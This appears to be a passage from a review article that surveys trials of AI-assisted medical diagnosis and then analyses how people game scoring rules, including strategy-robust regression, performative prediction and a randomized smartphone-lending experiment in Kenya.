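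Breda and colleagues tested a remedy for the first problem. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 users of the Fitbit app described their own symptoms to a chatbot based on Google's Gemini. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of five versions. One let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked follow-up questions, either taken from a list doctors learn in training or chosen by the chatbot.

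The researchers counted the chatbot as accurate if its top five suggestions included a diagnosis that the user reported receiving from a clinician. The versions that asked questions were on average about 28% more accurate than the one that let the user lead. Accuracy was 78% with standard questions and 72% with the chatbot's own, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians who read the same conversations were less accurate than the chatbot, but they could not ask questions of their own.

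So a chatbot can recover much of the missing information by asking for it. The study provides less evidence about the second problem, because it measured the chatbot's list of diagnoses and not what users believed or did afterwards. Its results also depend on self-reported diagnoses, which only 1,228 users provided.

### Doctors with language models

In a trial that Sánchez describes, access to GPT-4 did not clearly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though doctors know which details matter. Physicians with access scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

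Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) got a better result with a newer model in *First, do NOHARM*. They asked 101 American generalist physicians to write management plans for cases based on real requests for a specialist's advice. Each physician did two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. Plans scored higher if they included what specialists thought necessary and left out what could do harm, and more dangerous mistakes counted more heavily.

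Physicians did better when they had access to AI, and the improvement was larger among those who actually used it, but they still scored below many AI systems working alone. The main problem was again under-reliance. Physicians exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with the chatbot and often left its good suggestions out of their plans. If they had added everything it suggested, useful or harmful, their plans would have scored higher than either their actual plans or GPT-5.4's, because the physicians and the model made different mistakes.

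Writing style may explain some of that shortfall. The automatic grader usually counted an action as missing if the plan only implied it, and a busy physician may not write down every piece of routine advice that a chatbot would list. The physicians also weren't treating actual patients, so the trial cannot show whether the missing suggestions would have affected anyone's health.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Kenya that followed real patients. The researchers randomly gave half of 103 clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma, an AI that checked their notes during consultations. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the AI's most serious warnings and considered 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of those cases,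 partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's choice to follow or ignore the advice was justified in only 28% of cases.

Clinicians with the AI kept better notes and were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for the clinic and the clinician, the researchers estimated that the AI reduced the odds of failure by 23%, with an interval from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. Most primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, so even a real improvement in treatment would be hard to detect, and the AI may have had a small benefit even though the trial rules out a large one.

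Less experienced users may gain more. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomized trial of 68 students, in which those with a language model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. For one rare disease, the figures were 85% and 0%. This fits the pooled experiments, where AI help improved people's results most when the AI outperformed them. The trial also shows that people who know enough medicine to question a chatbot, but not enough to make the diagnosis alone, can benefit greatly from its advice.

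### Breast screening and colonoscopy

The largest trial in which AI clearly helped was MASAI, which randomized 105,934 women in Sweden's breast screening program. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI group, the AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and marked suspicious areas for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer were correctly cleared.

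According to Sánchez, the radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and AI reduced their reading by 44%. The extra cancers could have been harmless growths, so the trial's researchers also counted cancers found between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but AI is unlikely to have substantially increased the number of missed cancers. Nobody has yet measured the effect on deaths.

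AI also helped doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopies. Sánchez describes two trials of software that highlighted possible adenomas on the screen. The software raised the share of patients with at least one adenoma detected from 40.4% to 54.8% in a trial of 685 patients, and from 20.3% to 29.1% in a trial of 1,058. Much of the gain in the first trial came from small adenomas, and neither trial measured whether fewer people developed cancer.

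One likely reason for these successes is that the doctor can check the advice on the spot. A doctor can look again at a marked area in an image and judge whether it is suspicious, whereas a judge cannot check a prediction about what a defendant will do next month. The breast-screening AI also did part of the work itself, by allocating the radiologists' time. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend dividing tasks in this way, but found only three experiments that had tried it. The average effect was positive (g = 0.22) but too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. The Swedish trial showed an improvement over radiologists alone, but it had no AI-only group, so it could not show whether the combination was better than the AI alone.

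Using AI may also weaken the skills that doctors need to check it. In a before-and-after study that Sánchez cites, the adenoma detection rate in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after doctors began using AI routinely. The study had no randomized comparison, so something else may have caused the drop. If AI did cause it, comparing colonoscopies with and without AI at a hospital that already uses AI would exaggerate the benefit, because the doctors would be worse without AI than they used to be.

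## How people's responses undo a scoring rule

Doctors and judges act on a model's output, but the people it scores can change its inputs beforehand. They have a reason to if the score decides whether they get a loan, a job or public assistance.

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in a 1975 article on monetary policy. He observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. Goodhart's law is better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

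The Lucas critique, an argument Robert Lucas made in 1976, helps explain why. Suppose that in the past, firms hired more workers whenever prices rose unexpectedly. If a government then raises inflation on purpose to create jobs, firms may come to expect the higher prices and no longer hire more in response, so the old relationship breaks down. Lucas concluded that historical patterns are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because people's decisions depend on the policy in force.

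A scoring rule is a policy in this sense. Björkegren and colleagues list earlier cases of people gaming official rules, including school exams in New York, pollution monitoring in China and the regulation of fish vendors in Chile. Companies also spend many millions of dollars a year adjusting their websites to rank higher in search results. Manipulation is arguably a separate cause of the deployment gap, because the rule itself determines how people change their behavior and partly determines how much they change it.

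### How far a person moves

Suppose a lender sets each loan by the formula α + βx, where x is a feature such as the number of phone calls a person makes in a week. Everyone has a natural level of x, which is what they would do if nothing depended on it. Moving from there to another level, x*, costs them (c/2)(x* − x)², where c is their manipulation cost. Squaring the distance makes small changes cheap and large ones expensive. A person who values the loan at face value chooses x* to maximize

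α + βx* − (c/2)(x* − x)²

One more unit of x* adds β to the loan and costs c(x* − x) in effort. The person stops when the two are equal, so

x* = x + β/c

If each extra call adds 10 cents to the loan and c is 2, the person makes five extra calls. The intercept α doesn't affect behaviour, because everyone receives it whatever they do.

With several features, β becomes a list of weights, c becomes a matrix C, and the response is x* = x + C⁻¹β. The matrix allows for links between behaviours. For instance, someone who asks friends to call back may also send them more messages.

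Gaming should therefore follow the weights in the lender's formula, which a recession has no reason to do.

### A perfect rule that fails in use

Suppose the right loan for each person, y, equals their natural x, which has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Half the people can game easily, with 1/c = 2, and the other half can't change their x at all. People's ability to game is unrelated to their natural x.

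A developer who trains on data from before anyone had a reason to manipulate x will find the rule α = 0, β = 1, which has a squared error of 0 in any held-out test. Once the lender uses it, half the people raise their x by 2 and get loans that are too large by 2. The mean squared error is then (4 + 0)/2 = 2. Giving everyone the average loan would have produced an error of only 1.

Reweighting the old records fails here, as it did when loan applicants changed their shoes. In every old record y equals x, so the rule makes no errors on them under any weighting. But the relation between x and y has changed. Before deployment, people with an x of 2 should have received a loan of 2. Now some people at 2 started there and couldn't move, while others started at 0 and moved up. If x follows a bell curve, people who start at 0 are about seven times as common as people who start at 2, so the right loan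 for people observed at 2 is only 0.24 on average.

The lender can easily reduce the error from 2 to 1 by lowering every loan by 1, the average amount people moved. Nobody would change their behaviour in response, since α doesn't affect it. The remaining error comes entirely from uneven gaming. Two people with the same observed x may have different natural levels, but the rule gives them the same loan. If everybody had been equally able to game, with 1/c = 1, the average movement would have been the same and the correction would have reduced the error to 0.

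To reduce the remaining error, the lender has to lower β. Once α has been adjusted for the average movement, the error is

(1 − β)² + β⁴ × Var(1/c)

The first term is the error from giving a useful feature too little weight. The second is the noise from uneven gaming. In this example Var(1/c), the variance of 1/c, is 1. The noise falls quickly as β falls, because people move less and each unit of movement also has less effect on the loan.

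Björkegren and colleagues define a strategy-robust rule as one that minimizes the expected error after people have responded:

minimize over α and β: E[(y − α − β(x + β/c))²]

Ordinary regression minimizes the same expression without the term β/c. In the example, the robust rule has a β of about 0.59 and an error of about 0.289 on clean data. Anyone relying on a conventional test would reject it, because the original rule has no error on that data. But in use, the robust rule's error is still about 0.289, while the original's rises to 2.

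*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) confirms that standard cross-validation fails to detect the bias from gaming. It also shows that if people's cost of changing a feature rises with the square of the change, this bias is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. That gives a new justification for ridge regression, a common method that penalizes squared weights to prevent overfitting. However, the paper finds standard penalties inappropriate if the cost depends on the percentage by which people change a feature.

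A penalty that ignores how hard each feature is to game can also remove the wrong one. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a rule with two features, the more predictive of which was much easier to game. They applied lasso, another common method, which shrinks all the weights and drops the least useful features. As they increased the penalty, lasso first dropped the feature that was harder to game, because it was less predictive in the data without gaming. The strategy-robust rule instead moved weight towards that feature as gaming became easier.

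### Retraining on gamed data

The usual remedy is to retrain. In the example, a regression on the latest data gives a new weight of 1/(1 + β²), where β is the weight the lender was using when it collected the data. The table compares each rule's error in testing before use with its error in use. The retrained rules were tested on the latest gamed data, and the other two on clean data.

| Rule | β | Error in the test | Error in use |
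|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Retrained once | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Retrained twice | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.507 |
| Retrained many times | 0.68 | 0.318 | 0.318 |
| Strategy-robust | 0.59 | 0.289 | 0.289 |

The first retraining halves the weight, so people game less. The next batch of data is therefore cleaner and the feature looks more reliable, so the second retraining raises the weight again. The swings get smaller until β settles at 0.68. By then the deployment gap is zero, but the error is still about 10% higher than the robust rule's. Each retraining fits the weight to people's current behaviour without accounting for how a lower weight would lead them to game less.

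Retraining can spoil even a robust rule. Suppose the lender adopts the rule with β = 0.59 and later runs an ordinary regression on the data that rule produces. The regression gives a β of 0.74, with an apparent error of 0.258, but the error rises to 0.382 when the lender uses the new β.

In other cases the process never settles. If the people who can game the rule could move three times as far, with 1/c = 6, β would end up alternating between about 0.87 and 0.13. The rule with the higher β would have an error of 0.13 in the test and 9.04 in use each time it returned. The robust rule for the same people has a β of one third and an error of 0.56.

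Björkegren and colleagues report a simulation of this kind with three features. The first feature is the best predictor and the easiest to game. Gaming is ten times as hard for a random half of the people as for the rest.

| Rule | Error on training data | Error in use |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| Retrained once | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| Retrained twice | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| Strategy-robust | 7.27 | 6.86 |

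The first retraining shifts nearly all the weight from the first feature to the other two. People then stop gaming the first feature, so it becomes a good predictor again in the new data, and the second retraining restores its weight. After a thousand rounds the rule is still alternating between these two weightings, with errors of 8,401 and 1,101.

These enormous errors depend on extreme assumptions. Under the original rule, people who can easily game it raise the first feature by about 30 times its natural standard deviation. The robust rule is also less impressive than it looks, since giving everyone the average decision would have an error of about 10. The simulated designer also knows exactly how the difficulty of gaming varies across people, which a real designer would have to estimate.

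Retraining does better under milder conditions. Björkegren and colleagues note that using data from all earlier periods can reduce the swings. In simulations based on costs they measured in Kenya, retraining came close to the robust rule after about four rounds. After that, its predictions of income got slightly worse, and its predictions of intelligence got much worse, ending up less accurate than at the start.

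### Rules with a cut-off

Under a linear rule, everyone with the same manipulation cost moves by the same amount. But many decisions are a yes or a no, and people move only if reaching the cut-off is worth the cost. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015; published version 2016) models this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then responds. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The Contestant sees the rule and may change his features at a cost. The Jury wants its decision to be right for the Contestant's original features. Acceptance is worth 1 to the Contestant and rejection −1, so he will change his features to gain acceptance if doing so costs less than 2.

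One example is school admissions based on the number of books in a child's home. The number predicts success at school, but parents can buy books that nobody reads. Suppose, with invented figures, that a school should admit children from homes with at least 101 books, that admission is worth 2 to parents, and that each extra book costs them 0.1. Parents will buy up to 19 books, because 20 would cost as much as admission is worth. A cut-off of 101 would therefore also admit children from homes that started with as few as 82 books. If the school sets the cut-off at 120 instead, families that started with 101 books can just reach it, and families that started with 100 will not try.

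Every decision is then correct, but families with 101 to 119 books have to buy some they don't need. Hennessy and Goodhart warn that designers who ignore such costs choose rules that cause excessive and futile manipulation.

The solution also requires that books cost every family the same. If they cost rich families half as much, those families will buy up to 39. A cut-off of 120 then admits rich families that started with 81 books, while a cut-off of 140 rejects poorer families that started with 101 to 120. No single cut-off is right for both groups, so uneven gaming does lasting damage here too. *Strategic ML*, a conference tutorial (Rosenfeld, 2024), gives the general result that finding a good linear rule takes about as much data as usual if everyone faces the same costs, but can be impossible in the worst case if costs vary from person to person.

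Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for what they call separable costs. The designer assigns one value to a person's starting point and another to where they end up, and the cost of moving is the second value minus the first, or zero if that is negative. The cost of buying books has this form. For costs in general, they prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, which means no known method can do it quickly in every case.

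They tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assigned a cost to changing each of 15 features. For example, a spammer loses business by removing a web address but loses almost nothing by changing the review's length. Even when they gave their method somewhat inaccurate costs and allowed only a little gaming, it was more accurate than a standard classifier. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) reproduced the set-up and found that an ordinary classifier's accuracy fell from 81% to about 54% when spammers changed their reviews to get past it. Guessing would give 50%. Training with the correct cost function could bring accuracy back to about 80%.

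In both tests, the researchers calculated how each spammer would respond instead of observing real changes. Rosenfeld describes the field's experiments in general as semi-synthetic. Such tests can show how much a robust method gains if people behave as assumed, and how well it works if the researchers have misjudged, in particular ways, how difficult or expensive it is for people to change. They provide no evidence that real people respond this way.

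An alternative is to keep the rule secret, but Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy can last, because information gets out and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. Björkegren and colleagues add that a secret rule may fail suddenly when people discover how to exploit it.

### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, extended this analysis from gaming to any way in which a model can change its own data. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with settings θ. The model's average loss on those data is its performative risk:

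PR(θ) = E[loss(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here z is one person's features and outcome. The settings θ appear twice because they determine both the predictions and the data. An optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, so retraining would leave it unchanged. In the loan example, the rule with β = 0.59 is optimal among linear rules and the one with β = 0.68 is stable.

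The two can differ even when nobody is gaming the scoring rule. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast, and the same arithmetic applies to loans. A bank might charge risky borrowers higher rates, which make them more likely to default. The bank forecasts a default probability of 0.5 + θ for these borrowers, and their true probability is 0.7 + 0.2θ. For safe borrowers, the forecast is 0.5 − θ and the true probability is 0.3 − 0.2θ.

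If the bank keeps retraining, θ settles at 0.25. The model then forecasts that 75% of risky borrowers will default, and 75% do. But its mean squared error is 0.1875, and the bank could reduce this to 0.1833 by setting θ to one third. The model would then forecast that 83% of risky borrowers will default, and 77% would. The exaggerated forecast has a lower error because it pushes risky borrowers closer to certain default and safe borrowers closer to certain repayment, which makes both groups easier to predict. A model that is optimal for the bank can therefore be worse for some borrowers.

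Perdomo and colleagues also prove when retraining is certain to reach a stable model. Their condition depends on three quantities:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how much the data change when the model changes by one unit.
- b limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the data or the model change.
- m is the least curvature of the loss, or how sharply it rises on either side of its minimum.

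Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εb/m. If this factor is less than 1, repeated retraining converges to the stable model. If it is one half, ten rounds reduce the distance at least a thousandfold.

If the number is 1 or more, retraining may still converge, but it isn't guaranteed to. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation app that tells drivers leaving a concert which road is fastest. If they all take its advice, that road becomes congested. An app that then retrains on the congestion may send everyone to the other road next time, and keep switching forever. Here a tiny change in the forecast can redirect all the traffic, so the sensitivity has no limit. Perdomo and colleagues also show that if the loss is a straight line, with no curvature, retraining can jump between extremes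 however weakly people respond.

Stable and optimal models are provably close together if the data respond weakly to the model and the loss function is sharply curved. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) emphasize in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal when those conditions fail. They look for conditions under which a designer can minimize the performative risk directly.

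Optimal models are harder to find than stable ones. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a designer can check whether a model is stable using only the data it produces. To check whether it is optimal, the designer has to know what data every other model would produce. A good estimate of people's manipulation costs would let the designer predict much of this without deploying each model in turn.

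### Informative gaming and real improvement

Rosenfeld lists more than a dozen assumptions behind the standard model of strategic classification and describes ongoing work to relax them. The worked example relies on several of these assumptions, including that gaming is unrelated to merit, that changing x leaves y unchanged, and that people respond perfectly.

Suppose the people who can game easily are also those who deserve larger loans. Their y is 1 higher than their natural x, and everyone else's is 1 lower. On clean data the rule can't distinguish the two groups, so its lowest possible error is 1. If the lender uses β = 1, those who can game raise their x by 2, and everybody's y is now exactly x* − 1. With α set to −1 the rule makes no errors, because gaming has added information to x that the clean data lacked.

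Michael Spence made a similar argument about education in 1973. If able people find it easier to get a degree, a degree can be a sign of ability even if they learned nothing useful. Björkegren and colleagues' method allows for this by tending to put more weight on a feature that people can game if those who game it easily also have higher values of y, and less if they have lower values. It can do this only for differences in the ability to game that are visible in the training data, and other differences still count as noise.

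Some responses are real improvements because changing the feature also changes the outcome. Parents who buy books may read them with their children, who then do better at school. In the original loan example, suppose that when people raise x by one unit, y also rises by a fraction r of a unit. With β = 1 and α = 0, the error in use is 2(1 − r)². It is 2 if the change is pure gaming, 0.5 if half of it is real, and 0 if all of it is real. In the last case the average y has also risen by 1, so people are better off in a way that matters to the lender. A robust rule designed for pure gaming would give them less reason to improve.

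The designer can't tell from the features alone which of these is happening, because an unread book adds as much to the count as one a child has read. The designer has to observe outcomes as well. One way is to reward a random group for raising the feature and see whether their outcomes are better than those of similar people who got no reward. Björkegren and colleagues treat y as fixed. That seems reasonable for a trait such as intelligence over a few weeks, but less so for creditworthiness, which borrowers can improve.

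### People who don't optimize

Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, argue that defences against gaming can fail because people make predictable errors of judgement. They draw on prospect theory, which predicted lottery choices well across subject pools. People may treat effort as a loss and give it too much weight, or judge an outcome against what they expected. They may also overestimate a small chance of success.

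Lv and colleagues identify two ways for a defence to fail. Over-defence happens when people game less than the designer expected. A school that sets its cut-off at 120 books will wrongly reject a family that has 105 and doesn't think of buying more. Under-defence happens when people game more than is rational. A family with 90 books might buy 30 more and get in, even though the books cost 3 and acceptance is worth only 2. They prove that accuracy falls in both cases if enough people behave this way, but the proofs don't establish how many do. The researchers also propose a method that builds these biases into the model of how people respond.

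In the loan example, the robust rule has an unnecessary error of 0.289 if nobody games. If the people who can game move twice as far as expected, its error rises to 0.77, but the original rule's error would be 8. Defending against gaming that never happens is therefore a smaller mistake here than leaving the rule unprotected when people do game, though this depends on how much they were able to game in the first place. Björkegren and colleagues warn that a robust rule could do much worse than an ordinary one if their assumptions about people's responses are wrong.

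People may also be unsure what the rule is. In the linear model, this uncertainty makes no difference on average if their beliefs about β are correct on average. But people who dislike risk will game the rule less when they are unsure of it. A designer could exploit this by keeping the rule vague, but then people would not know how an institution is judging them.

### Effects that are not gaming

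Gaming is only one way for a model to change its data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews a classification of six types of feedback loop, including strategic behaviour. In a more alarming type, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment because a hospital's model predicts that a patient will die, and the patient then dies. A prediction can also prevent the outcome it predicts, as when a sepsis alert leads to early treatment.

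A strategy-robust rule would not help in either case, because nobody changed a feature to get a better decision. The hospital would need to know how patients fare with and without the treatment that the prediction triggers. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that the bank could predict default separately for each interest rate, which might account for the effect of the rate. They consider strategic changes by customers harder to fix.

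These examples weaken the claim that manipulation is the only predictable cause of failure, because a bank that had varied its rates at random could also predict how a higher rate affects default. The narrower claim that manipulation is a distinct cause is better supported. Manipulation requires that people have something to gain and some ability to change their features, and its specific remedy is to account for how easily they can change each one.

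Trying a model on a small group first may not reveal such effects. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider a job centre that gives training to people whom a model expects to stay unemployed. If the training works, those people find jobs sooner, and the data from the trial no longer describe the people who have yet to go through the programme. In the worst case, the predictions appear accurate in the trial group but are wrong for the wider population. Using German employment records, the researchers calculated an upper limit on the resulting error, which grew as the centre assigned more people to training. The actual error could be much smaller.

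Outside events also change the data while people are responding to the model. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, describe the data at time t as a mixture:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − wₜ) D(θ) + wₜ Pₜ

D(θ) is the part of the data that responds to the model, Pₜ is the part that changes for other reasons, and wₜ is Pₜ's share of the data. Each retraining now multiplies the distance from the current stable model by at most (1 − wₜ)εb/m, so a larger share of data that the model cannot influence lowers this limit. If εb/m is 1.6 and all the data respond to the model, there is no guarantee of convergence. If only half of them respond, the limit falls to 0.8 and each retraining brings the model closer to the current stable one.

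However, outside events also move the stable model. Lee and Zrnic prove that the total extra loss from retraining, compared with always using the current stable model, is limited by how far the stable model moves in total. Retraining can therefore keep up with slow changes, such as an ageing population, but retrained models may always be out of date if conditions fluctuate rapidly.

A lender that sees only the mixed data cannot tell how much of the change its own rule caused. It could find out by randomly assigning similar people to rules with different weights during the same weeks.

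## The Kenyan smartphone experiment

Björkegren and colleagues compared ordinary and strategy-robust formulas in Nairobi. They built an app that recorded how people used their phones and paid them according to what a formula inferred about them. They randomly assigned people to one type of formula or the other, and also randomized whether people could read it. In October 2025, they still knew of no other study that had estimated a strategy-robust formula, put it into use and measured its performance against real gaming.

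### An app modelled on digital lenders

Many Kenyans use digital credit, which is small loans from apps that score applicants by how they use their phones. Björkegren and colleagues cite an estimate that 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding at the time of the experiment. Fraudsters had already learned to game these lenders. According to a 2015 Bloomberg story, one fraudster used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for several months, then took $30,000 in a day.

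The Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, enrolled 1,557 adult smartphone owners and helped them install the app. It recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use, such as the number of calls, the timing of texts and the battery level. Every Wednesday the app offered a new challenge, which participants had to accept before seeing its terms, so nobody could turn one down because of them. Busara paid participants by mobile money a week later. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so they paid rewards about the size of a typical digital loan, which was $4.80.

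The experiment lasted 27 weeks and ended in January 2020, when about 970 people were still taking part. It had three stages:

- In weeks without incentives, participants received a fixed payment whatever they did, which revealed their natural phone use.
- In other weeks, the app paid them for a single behaviour, such as receiving calls, at a randomly chosen rate.
- In the last eight weeks, it paid them according to what it guessed about them, for example that they had a high income.

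The first two stages overlapped. After their first week, roughly a third of participants had a week without incentives while the rest were paid for one behaviour.

### Measuring manipulation costs

A typical challenge in the second stage offered 12 Kenyan shillings, or about 12 US cents, for every incoming call that week, up to 250 shillings. A few challenges instead deducted money for each call or text. Because the rates were random, the researchers could attribute differences in behaviour to the pay.

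In the response model from the previous section, pay of β per unit raises a behaviour by β/c, so dividing the pay by the change in behaviour gives the manipulation cost, c. Each extra cent per text led people to send about 24.5 more texts a week, which implies a c of about 0.04. The researchers' full estimate, which also allows for differences between people, was 0.035. The table shows some of their estimates and how much a reward of one cent per unit would increase each behaviour for an average person.

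| Behaviour | Manipulation cost (c) | Extra per week for one cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Text sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Text received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Text sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 18 |
| Call made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Call received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different person who sends a text | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Texts are cheap to send, unlike calls. Receiving calls was more than twice as hard to change as making them, perhaps because it requires somebody else to call. More complicated features, such as how much the number of texts varies from day to day, appeared harder still. The method may exaggerate this difficulty, because it assumes that a behaviour is hard to change unless the data show otherwise.

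Pay clearly changed behaviour overall, but the individual estimates are imprecise. Björkegren and colleagues print detailed results for five behaviours, and none of the effects is statistically significant on its own. Paying for one behaviour could also change another. For instance, people sent more texts when the app paid them for missed incoming calls, perhaps to ask friends to ring. But only about 5% of these side effects were significant, which is what chance alone would produce, so the researchers set them all to zero.

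People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. Those who rated their technical skills as advanced found it 9% easier on average, and someone at the 90th percentile of ability to game the rule found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. As in the loan example, a rule can correct for the average shift but not for these differences between people.

The researchers had trouble measuring the spread, because ordinary weekly changes in phone use can look like gaming. They therefore shrank their raw estimates by a factor they chose themselves, which made the strength of the correction partly a judgement. They had no results to guide the choice before the final stage, so they picked a factor large enough to make the robust rules noticeably different from the ordinary ones. After several weeks of results, they checked the factor against people's behaviour and kept it, apart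 from trying another value in one week.

### Ordinary or robust, hidden or disclosed

In the final stage, the researchers used the app to try to predict eight traits, including income, marital status and whether a person scored above the median on a reasoning test. They assigned each person an ideal payment for each trait, from 0 to 1,000 shillings (about $10). For the reasoning test, the ideal payment was 1,000 shillings for people above the median and nothing for the rest. For income, it rose with earnings up to the 90th percentile.

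The ordinary rules came from lasso, fitted to data from the weeks without incentives. The robust rules used the same data plus the estimated manipulation costs. Neither kind could use more than three features, partly so that participants could read the formulas on small screens. These are the two rules for income, with payments in cents:

ordinary = 301 + 0.625 × calls made − 0.395 × texts sent + 0.065 × texts received

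robust = 305 + 0.542 × calls made − 0.107 × texts sent − 0.121 × evening texts

The number of texts a person sends predicts income but is easy to change, so the robust rule gives it about a quarter of its original weight. The rule keeps most of the weight on calls, which are about 14 times as costly to change.

Each week the researchers randomly assigned every participant a trait and either a hidden or a disclosed formula. People with a hidden formula learned only that they could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they were a high earner. People with a disclosed formula saw it in plain language, along with sliders that showed their payment for different numbers of calls and texts. Once people had seen the formula for a trait, they were never assigned a hidden formula for that trait.

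### The effect of disclosure

The next table gives the root mean squared error of the payments, averaged over the eight traits.

| | Ordinary rules | Robust rules |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks without incentives | $3.660 | $3.737 |
| In use, formula hidden | $3.780 | $3.710 |
| In use, formula disclosed | $4.641 | $4.130 |

When the formulas were disclosed, the robust rules' error was 11% lower than the ordinary rules', a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.021). When the formulas were hidden, the two errors were nearly equal, and the small difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.089).

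The disclosed ordinary rules had a deployment gap of $0.98, from $4.641 to $3.660. The first row uses the training data, not a held-out test, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. Only $0.12 of the gap appeared while the formulas were hidden, and the other $0.86 came with disclosure. A change in season or in the economy cannot explain that $0.86, because hidden and disclosed formulas were in use during the same weeks. For the disclosed robust rules, the whole gap was $0.39.

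Disclosing the ordinary rules raised their error by 23%, while disclosing the robust rules raised theirs by 11%. An institution that replaced hidden ordinary rules with disclosed robust ones would see its error rise by 9.3%, from $3.780 to $4.130.

People who could not see the formula hardly gamed it, apparently because they didn't know what to change. When the app offered them a reward for looking like a high earner, they made slightly fewer calls and sent slightly more texts on average. The formula rewarded more calls and fewer texts, though both changes in behaviour could be due to chance. Across all traits, behaviour moved in the rewarded direction in 38.5% of cases when the formula was hidden and 75.4% when it was disclosed.

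### Where the improvement came from

The income rules contributed little to the result. When participants could see the formulas, the ordinary rule had an error of $3.675 and the robust rule $3.484, but with only 90 and 74 weekly observations, this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.495). Participants also had little to gain from gaming the income rules. Given the estimated costs of changing behavior, an average person who saw the ordinary income formula would send about 11 fewer texts, make one more call and earn about 5 cents more.

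Phone use also predicted income poorly. Ten features together explained about 3% of the variation in it. Paying everyone the same amount would therefore have had an error only about 1% higher than a rule that used all ten, and people could not have raised their payments by changing how they used their phones.

For the reasoning test, paying everyone $5 would have been more accurate than using either rule. The ideal payment was either nothing or $10, so a flat $5 would always miss by exactly $5. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), the first paper on the experiment, gives separate results for this trait. The ordinary rule missed by $5.15 when hidden and $5.32 when disclosed, while the robust rule missed by $5.17 when hidden and $5.14 when disclosed. Some of this error may have arisen because the researchers lowered the fixed part of the payments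 to save money.

Most of the robust rules' advantage in the 2020 results came from a third trait, phone activity, which the researchers calculated from the calls and texts in each participant's first week. Because this trait is itself a measure of phone use, twelve phone-use features explained 76% of its variation. The formula could therefore put large weights on those features, which made gaming much more profitable. When the formula was disclosed, the ordinary rule missed by $5.76 and the robust rule by $4.01, a difference of $1.75, compared with $0.21 for income and $0.19 for the reasoning test.

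The October 2025 paper covers eight traits, but three of them come from phone use in the first week. In an appendix dated August 2026, Björkegren and colleagues add that they chose traits partly because the ordinary and robust rules for them differed, and acknowledge that such traits may be unusually sensitive to gaming. The 11% improvement is therefore probably larger than a robust rule would achieve for a randomly chosen trait.

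The appendix also repeats the analysis without people whom the app had previously paid to change the behaviours used in the rule they faced. These people had practice at gaming those behaviours, and the researchers had used their responses to estimate the costs of changing them. Among the rest, the disclosed robust rules still had lower error than the disclosed ordinary ones, at $4.113 against $4.682. But disclosure no longer raised the ordinary rules' error, which was higher when the rules were hidden, at $5.118. That last figure has a standard error of $0.452, so the reversal may be due to chance, but it makes the 23% estimate of disclosure's effect less secure than the comparison between the two kinds of rule.

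### A forecast that was far too high

The researchers also used their response model to forecast the errors when the rules were disclosed. The forecast for the robust rules was $4.018, close to the actual $4.130, but the forecast for the ordinary rules was $7.777, far above the actual $4.641.

One possible reason is that the model puts no limit on gaming, whereas the app never paid more than 1,000 shillings. The model also assumes that a few people have extreme gaming ability. Since an average person could gain only about 5 cents from the ordinary income formula, those few people must cause almost all the damage the model forecasts for it. Participants' gaming seems to have been less extreme.

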